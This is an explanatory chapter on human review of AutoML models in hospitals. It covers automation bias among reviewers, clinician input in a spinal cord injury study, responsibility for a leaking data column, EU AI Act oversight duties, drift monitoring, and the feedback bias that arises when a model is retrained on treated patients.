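Experiments on AutoML have mostly measured trust, which is a poor guide to whether people notice faults. *Fits and Starts* describes an experiment in which people who interacted with a machine-learning model became less confident in it, even when their guidance had made it more accurate.

Research on other automated advice gives some direct evidence, and it is discouraging. The EDPS summarises three experiments:

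- In 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, and this happened to experienced radiologists too.
- In 2021, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, they made significantly worse choices.
- In a recent EU study of hiring and lending, 1,400 professionals took part in experiments in which some received AI recommendations. They were no more inclined to follow a system designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

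The EDPS doesn't give error rates for these experiments, so a hospital can't use its summary to estimate how many faults a reviewer will miss. The participants judged individual cases, whereas someone approving a model examines a whole pipeline. Reviewing a pipeline might be easier, because the reviewer has more time and evidence, or harder, because a leak needn't make any single prediction look wrong.

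The EDPS cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain from a correct answer. Other research found that explanations increased over-reliance, as could happen with leakage. For example, a chart might show that the hospital's model relies mainly on a patient's level of care. A doctor would find this reassuring, because patients on comfort care are more likely to die, but the chart doesn't show when someone entered the value.

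Organisations sometimes check reviewers by measuring how often they agree with the system, but the agreement rate alone does not show whether reviewers catch its mistakes. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If a program is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, an officer who agrees with it 95% of the time overrules it 50 times. The officer might have corrected all 50 mistakes, or might have overruled 50 correct recommendations and left every mistake in place.

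A better measure is the share of known faults that a reviewer finds. Airport security uses software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A hospital could plant faults in practice reviews, such as a column recorded after the prediction time, a patient who appears in both training and test data, or a log that shows two uses of the test set. It could test an automatic checker, such as the evaluation agent that Du and colleagues propose, on the same cases. Ten planted faults are too few to rate one person. If a reviewer finds eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%.

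How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same faults. If each misses 30% of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 9%. If both rely on the same one-page summary, they will tend to miss the same ones. It is probably better for one to read the code while the other asks the ward staff about the columns, and for both to write down their verdicts before they talk.

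### What clinicians added to a model of spinal cord injury

Chou, Torres-Espin and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-augmented automated machine learning optimizes hemodynamic predictors of spinal cord injury outcome*, show what specialists can contribute to the modelling. Several members of the team worked for DataRobot, an AutoML company. The team had records of 74 patients treated between 2005 and 2011, with 46 features per patient, and wanted to predict whether a patient's injury grade would improve before discharge. With so few patients, the results depended heavily on how the data were randomly split, so the team repeated ten-fold cross-validation 25 times and averaged the results.

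The software then removed the least important features a few at a time. For a boosted-tree model, it removed a feature that measured how many minutes a patient's blood pressure had spent below 76 mmHg during surgery. Clinical experts and earlier research linked low blood pressure to worse recovery, so the team told the software to keep that feature and ran the reduction again. Log loss improved from 0.52 to 0.48, while AUROC stayed at 0.87. Chou and colleagues think the software had removed the feature because it overlapped with other measurements from the same operation.

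They next tried the finished models on 59 patients from 2015 onwards, 14 of whom had improved:

| Method | Correct among the 14 who improved | Correct among the 45 who didn't | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 11 features | 9 | 14 | 23 of 59 |
| Logistic regression, 9 features | 13 | 15 | 28 of 59 |
| Predict no improvement for everyone | 0 | 45 | 45 of 59 |

The boosted trees were no better than chance. Of the 40 patients they predicted would improve, nine did (23%), compared with 24% of the whole group. The team grouped patients from both periods by their features and found that two kinds of patient had become rare: those who waited a very long time for surgery, and those whose blood pressure stayed low for a long time during it. The clinicians recognised that this was because guidelines had changed, and surgeons now operated sooner and worked harder to prevent low blood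 pressure.

This explains convincingly why the patients differed, but it is probably not the whole reason the model failed. Cutting the feature list had raised the boosted trees' AUROC from 0.67 to 0.87, but some of that rise was probably luck, because the team had chosen the length of the list by its score on the same 74 patients. The study therefore supports only a limited claim for expert review. Clinicians spotted a questionable choice by the software and later explained a change in the patients. But the improvement they brought about was on the development data, and the model still failed, which only the test on later patients revealed.

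Specialists can also check a model without learning how it works. Khuat and colleagues describe a study of deaths in intensive care in which a program turned patient records into simple rules, each describing a group of patients. Clinicians judged whether each group's risk was higher or lower than average, and a new model gave less weight to the rules where their judgments differed most from the data. A hospital could also use these differences to look for leaks, by checking where the records for a surprisingly high-risk group came from.

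### What an approver needs

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research published in 2024. The person overseeing a system must have a means of intervening, the information to judge the system's decisions, real freedom to overrule them, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS is writing about people who oversee a system in use, but the conditions apply equally to people who approve models.

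An organisation can appoint a reviewer and still make the review useless. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too many clients and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automatically generated debts to the welfare system, but management set targets for the number of debt notices, and many employees sent them out without a proper review.

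A hospital could repeat either mistake by giving its approver only an hour to review each model, or by judging the innovation team by how many models it releases. The approver should face no penalty for refusing a model. The EDPS also recommends training reviewers on examples of the system's failures and having them record their own judgement before they see the system's. Such training can make reviewers less likely to defer to the system. Before opening the results, an approver could write down which features should matter and roughly how well a model could perform.

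AutoML software may make human review harder. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, examined eight AutoML tools, including AutoGluon and DataRobot, for use in hiring. Most gave users no meaningful way to override decisions that affected fairness, and often kept no record of who had changed what. Few warned users about bias, so people without training had to find it themselves. Narayanan simulated how non-experts would use the tools and didn't observe real users, so the thesis is better evidence about missing functions than about how often users make mistakes.

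### Who answers for a leaking column

Suppose an analyst at the hospital builds the early-warning model on a vendor's code-free platform. One column records each patient's level of care, from full treatment to comfort care only. Nurses enter it at admission, as the hospital has documented, but doctors change it if the patient gets worse, and the database keeps only the latest value. In the records of past patients, the column therefore often reflects their last days.

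The platform reports an AUROC of 0.95, the medical director approves the model, and the hospital releases it. The model had predicted 15 of 20 deaths in cross-validation, but it predicts only seven of the first 20 after release. Responsibility is unclear because each party controlled part of the work and relied on someone else for the rest.

The vendor's best argument is that it couldn't have known from the uploaded file that the hospital overwrites the column. It had instructed customers to check what every column means, and only the hospital could do that. But the vendor sells its platform to people without training in machine learning, so it should expect them to miss this kind of problem. It could at least have warned the analyst that one column accounted for most of the score.

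The analyst can say that she followed the hospital's documentation and every step the platform showed her. Her managers didn't give her training in leakage or time to visit the wards. But a quick look at current patients would probably have shown that far fewer were on comfort care than in the past records, which should have made her ask why.

The medical director is an expert in medicine, not databases. He saw an excellent score and a list of features that made clinical sense, and the platform gave him no way to inspect the search. But he could have refused to sign until someone told him when each value became available. If he felt unable to refuse, the hospital had given him the title without leaving him free to withhold approval.

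The hospital, as deployer, has the weakest case of the four, even though it appointed qualified people, followed its procedure and bought from an established company. It controlled the records, the staffing, the procedure and the decision to release, and its patients had no dealings with the vendor. The vendor would bear more responsibility if it had advertised automatic leakage detection. How a court divided the blame would depend on the contract and national law.

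The EDPS warns against making a scapegoat of the last person in the chain and recommends asking why the procedure let the mistake through. Blaming the director alone would be easy but of little use, because a replacement would get the same one-page summary.

Making the software more capable doesn't remove the problem of assigning responsibility. Khuat and colleagues compare a fully automated modelling system to an aeroplane's autopilot. The manufacturer may be liable for a mechanical failure, but nobody has made the autopilot responsible for the flight. The comparison slightly overstates how well equipped the hospital's approver is, since the approver has nothing like a pilot's training or instruments. Khuat and colleagues think responsibility is harder to assign when systems set their own sub-problems. People might then blame the inventor of the algorithm, the developer, the user, the machine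 or nobody.

The hospital can avoid much of the argument by assigning responsibility before release. The database manager could answer for when each column becomes available, the analyst for the data split and the use of the test set, and the director for the decision to use the model. The contract could make the vendor answer for faults in the software and for any check it claims to perform.

### What the EU AI Act requires

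The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) divides responsibility differently. An organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is its provider, and one that uses a system in its work is a deployer. The hospital would probably be both, even though the vendor's platform did the search. The heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Narayanan likewise argues that AutoML tools come under the rules on automated hiring once employers use them to make employment decisions.

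Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover the system in use and don't require a person to approve each stage of an automated search, so an organisation that wants the four approvals has to introduce them itself.

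Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must prepare technical documentation covering the data, main design choices, tests and oversight arrangements, and keep it for ten years. The system must also log events automatically while in use, and the provider and deployer must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. A company that supplies tools for the system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs, though free and open-source tools are largely exempt. A hospital could use this rule to ask its vendor for the search logs.

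The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply its rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, the date was 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Anyone planning a release should therefore check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their type of system.

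### Records that make a model traceable

A reviewer who arrives a year later should be able to find out what the software tried, what people knew and who agreed to what. That takes the following records:

- **Data version.** Keep the date of extraction, the query that produced the table, and a checksum, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Add the source of each column and the time its values become available, which the provenance check also needs.
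- **Split.** List which patients were in each part, using anonymous numbers.
- **Search space.** Record the permitted algorithms, the range of each hyperparameter, the score and the time limit.
- **Candidates.** Save the settings and validation score of every one, including failed and abandoned runs.
- **Random seeds and software versions.** The seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. Note the hardware too, because some calculations on graphics chips vary slightly even with the same seed.
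- **Use of the test set.** Log each time a person or program read it, and any change to the model afterwards.
- **Agent's work.** If an agent built the model, keep its instructions, the version of the language model, the code and the commands it ran.
- **Approvals.** Note who approved or refused, when, and on what grounds, and save the exact pages they saw.

In the hospital's case, these records could change who deserves the blame. They might show that the analyst had asked the ward about the column and got a wrong answer, or that she had dismissed a warning from the platform. They might also include a candidate without the column that scored 0.86, which would have raised questions if anyone had looked.

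Such records can be easier to keep with AutoML than with manual work. Xin and colleagues interviewed one user whose platform wrote the documents needed for legal compliance, and another who liked that the full history would remain if he left the company. But software can record only what passes through it, so its records won't show that someone asked a nurse about a column.

Platforms also differ in how much information they provide about the models they build. When Xin and colleagues compared the large cloud services, Google's gave only general information about the final model, while Microsoft's and Amazon's summarised the models they had tried, and Amazon's also let users export the code. Those products have changed since, so a buyer should build a small trial model and export its records before signing a contract.

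## Monitoring and retraining after release

A team approves a model based on data from past patients, but patients and hospitals keep changing. Regularly retraining the model on the latest records often works, and an AutoML system makes this easy because it can repeat its search. But retraining can also make the model dangerous, because those records include the effects of the model's own warnings.

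### Two kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time that makes a model less accurate or less relevant. In covariate drift, the inputs change. If the hospital opens a stroke unit, for example, it will admit more elderly patients. In concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. After a better treatment for sepsis arrives, patients with the same blood results die less often.

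A common check for covariate drift is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts a column's values into groups and compares each group's share of the patients then and now:

PSI = sum over the groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If patients over 80 rise from 20% to 40% of admissions, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.2 × ln 2 + (−0.2) × ln 0.75, or about 0.20. By convention, 0.1 to 0.25 is moderate drift and anything higher is severe. Calculating the PSI doesn't require patient outcomes, so the hospital can do it every day. But the PSI can't detect concept drift, because the inputs may look the same while the risks change. It also examines one column at a time, so it misses changes in how columns combine, and it can raise an alarm over a column that the model barely uses.

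To detect concept drift, someone has to compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose the hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, the model predicts 20 deaths, and 30 patients die. If the model were still right, chance would produce 30 or more deaths in only about 2% of months, so the hospital should investigate. Smaller changes take longer to notice. If deaths rose to an average of 25 a month, the count would reach 30 in fewer than one month in five, and the hospital would wait an average of five or six months for an alarm. Control charts that add up monthly deviations can detect small changes sooner, but no method can avoid the wait for outcomes, which is 30 days for a 30-day death rate and can be three years for a loan. Comparing totals can also miss errors that cancel out.

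In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tracked drift at a hospital near Perth, Australia. They trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients the hospital would admit, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The column for the patient's main complaint had a PSI above 0.25 in all but one quarter. The table shows averages over the six years. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and observed admission rates, and bed error is the daily error in the predicted number of beds needed.

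| Model | AUROC | Calibration error | Bed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.875 | 4.7 points | 7.4 |
| Retrained every six months | 0.893 | 2.6 points | 4.0 |
| Retrained every three months | 0.892 | 2.8 points | 4.5 |

In development, the original model had an AUROC of 0.860 and a calibration error of 1.2 points. In the later years, its average AUROC was higher, but its calibration error was roughly four times as large. The bed error of 7.4 is about 12% of the roughly 62 patients admitted each day. Retraining helped, but retraining every three months was no better than every six. (The paper's abstract swaps the bed errors of the two retrained models.) Even with retraining, the bed error grew over the years. Williams and colleagues point out that each new model was trained on all the earlier data, which can outweigh a recent change.

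At least one AutoML model has been tested prospectively in live use. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model that predicts death after surgery. Its AUROC fell by a small but statistically significant amount in the live test. The original data included outpatients, while the live test covered inpatients, which may explain some of the drop.

### Automatic retraining step by step

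An automatic retraining system works roughly like this:

1. A schedule or a drift alarm triggers the process.
2. The software adds recent cases to the training data and repeats the search, or refits the existing type of model.
3. It scores the new model and the current one on the same recent cases, which neither has learned from.
4. If the new model wins, the software releases it to a small share of users, such as one ward, and then to everyone. Engineers call this a canary release.
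5. If something goes wrong, the software restores the previous model, along with its data-preparation code and alarm threshold. This is a rollback.

The third step uses data that could have gone into training. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated a model for nausea after surgery that retrained after every ten patients, with 40% of new patients reserved for retraining and 60% for monitoring. The model's AUROC had dropped to 0.59 early in the pandemic, and retraining raised it to only 0.63. The comparison also needs a margin, because if the two models are equally good, the new one will look better about half the time and the hospital will keep replacing its model for no reason.

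A rollback based on accuracy has to wait until outcomes are known. A sudden jump in the number of alarms can trigger a rollback the same day, although the rollback can't undo treatment that doctors have already given.

People add little to the second step if the columns, the outcome and the list of algorithms stay fixed. They are more useful at the first step, because software can detect a change without identifying its cause. If a laboratory has started reporting creatinine in different units, the hospital should fix the conversion instead of retraining the model on a mixture of units. A person should also approve the replacement model, as with the original release, at least when a mistake could injure patients.

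Few modelling agents cover any of this. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 45 agents in 2025. Their table lists only DS-Agent as handling deployment, though they also credit AutoML-Agent with it in the text. None of the 45 demonstrated automatic drift detection or incremental retraining, and the survey describes canary releases and automatic rollback mainly as things agents could do. It covers papers from 2023 to 2025, and newer agents can probably write the code for all five steps. But MLE-bench and similar tests end when the agent submits its predictions, so a high score on them is no evidence that an agent can maintain a model for a year.

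### How a successful model misleads its successor

Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients with dangerous blood results, 20% of whom would die with ordinary care. Doctors respond to its warnings with a treatment that halves mortality, so 100 die instead of 200. The hospital's records now show a death rate of 10% for these patients, and a model retrained on the records will predict a 10% risk for similar patients. That prediction is accurate only while doctors keep treating such patients as if their risk were 20%, and the lower figure gives doctors less reason to do so.

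Automatic retraining wouldn't catch the mistake. The calibration check would raise an alarm because 100 patients had died when the model had predicted 200 deaths. The new model would then score better in the comparison on recent patients, because its prediction of 10% matches their records. A rollback would come only after more patients had died.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens when a hospital repeats this. A higher predicted risk leads to more treatment and fewer deaths, which lowers the next model's prediction. The lower prediction then leads to less treatment and more deaths. The table continues the example for two kinds of doctors, assuming that each new model learns only from the latest 1,000 patients. The first kind treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15% and nobody else. The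 second kind treat in proportion to the predicted risk, so a prediction of 20% cuts mortality by half and a prediction of 10% cuts it by a quarter.

| Model | Cut-off at 15%: predicted risk | Cut-off at 15%: deaths | In proportion: predicted risk | In proportion: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 100 | 20% | 100 |
| First retrained | 10% | 200 | 10% | 150 |
| Second retrained | 20% | 100 | 15% | 125 |
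| Third retrained | 10% | 200 | 12.5% | 138 |
| Long run | Alternates | Alternates | 13.3% | 133 |

Roughly speaking, the predictions settle if a one-point rise in predicted risk lowers mortality by less than one point, and alternate if it lowers mortality by more. In the second example, they settle at 13.3%. This prediction is accurate because 13.3% of patients die when they get the amount of treatment that a predicted risk of 13.3% prompts. Liley and colleagues describe such a score as predicting its own effect. The hospital would see a perfectly calibrated model, but 33 more patients would die than with the original one.

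### What simulations found

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the problem with real intensive-care records. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death. In the mildest version, doctors averted 5% of the deaths the model correctly predicted. The table shows the results after one retraining, with the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths. Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm.

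| Measure | Model had no effect on care | Doctors averted 5% of predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| AUPRC | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 |

False alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk. These effects are surprisingly large for so few averted deaths. The averted deaths may not be the only cause, because the simulation also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model correctly rated as safe, and that 1% of them would die as a result.

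In the later journal version, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The study also found that using one model can make the data less reliable for another. Preventing kidney injury prevents some deaths, so a new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after a hospital had used a model that predicts kidney injury.

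Treatment can also make a sound model look faulty before anyone retrains it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. The model appeared to perform worse as it prevented more deaths. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, its measured recall was off by about 40% and its measured precision by about 65%.

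Records can also count a false alarm as correct. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and doctors switch to palliative care, the patient may then die. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated doctors who always trusted the model. A random forest not updated after 1997 did better than one updated every year, although yearly updates were better when predictions had no effect on care. In another test, AUROC stayed stable while false alarms multiplied. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and the effect was weaker when doctors were more sceptical.

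Retraining helped in the Perth study because no doctor was acting on the predictions, so the predictions couldn't change the outcomes. Such a study can show how well retraining handles ordinary drift, but not whether retraining is safe once a model influences treatment. The studies of feedback are also simulations, so they don't show how large feedback's effect is in a working hospital.

### Remedies and what they cost

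Most remedies require the hospital to record which predictions doctors acted on, and Vaid and colleagues recommend starting immediately. The hospital can then leave the affected patients out of the new training data. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, dropping every flagged patient worked best. But this leaves few deaths to learn from, because flagged patients are the ones most likely to die. In the main simulation by Vaid and colleagues, the available corrections did not restore the lost specificity.

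Ansari and colleagues warn that the seemingly simpler option of adding a column that records the treatment can backfire, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients and the model may learn to associate treatment with danger.

Liley and colleagues discuss keeping a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors don't see the score. If the hospital randomly assigned 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients to this group, about 20 would die. The 95% confidence interval for their risk would be 13% to 29%, which excludes the retrained model's estimate of 10%. But the treatment would have saved about ten of them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating requires recent data on care without the model. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding predictions may put patients at risk once the model is part of standard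 care.

A hold-out is easier to justify when withholding the alert does less harm. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers a model that advises doctors not to order a laboratory test when it can predict the result. If doctors follow the advice, the hospital never learns whether the prediction was right. Showing the alerts at random solves this problem, and a patient whose doctor sees no alert just has an extra test.

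Ansari and colleagues propose calculating what would have happened without the model. If the treatment halves mortality and all 1,000 flagged patients got it because of the warning, 100 deaths mean that 200 patients would have died without it, so the original 20% risk estimate was right. The method recovered the model's true performance in their simulations, but it needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect. A hospital that believed the treatment cut mortality by only 40% would calculate a risk of 16.7%. Without a hold-out set or a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, a hospital shouldn't let software retrain and replace a model that changes treatment.

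### Approving future changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device may need a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get specified future changes approved along with the original device. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the final guidance to 18 August 2025, after a version from December 2024. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain:

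- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and quality systems and explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

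An unrestricted AutoML search probably wouldn't fit within such a plan. The maker has to describe the change in advance, which is hardly possible if the search may pick any features and any algorithm. It would be harder still with an agent that writes new code each time. A narrow search seems much more suitable. If a company sold the hospital's early-warning model as a device, its plan might include the following:

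| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Modifications | Refit the boosted trees every six months for adult inpatients, using the same 20 features; search only tree depth and learning rate, within stated ranges |
| Methods | Test on the latest six months of patients; require calibration and recall at least as good as the current model's; restore the old model if daily alarms double |
| Impact | Estimate the harm from missed deaths and false alarms, including those caused by learning from treated patients |

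Adding a new blood test, extending the model to children or switching to a neural network would fall outside this plan. If the company tests each new model only on patients whose treatment the old model influenced, it could follow the approved plan exactly and still release a model that gives a score of 10% to patients whose risk is 20%.
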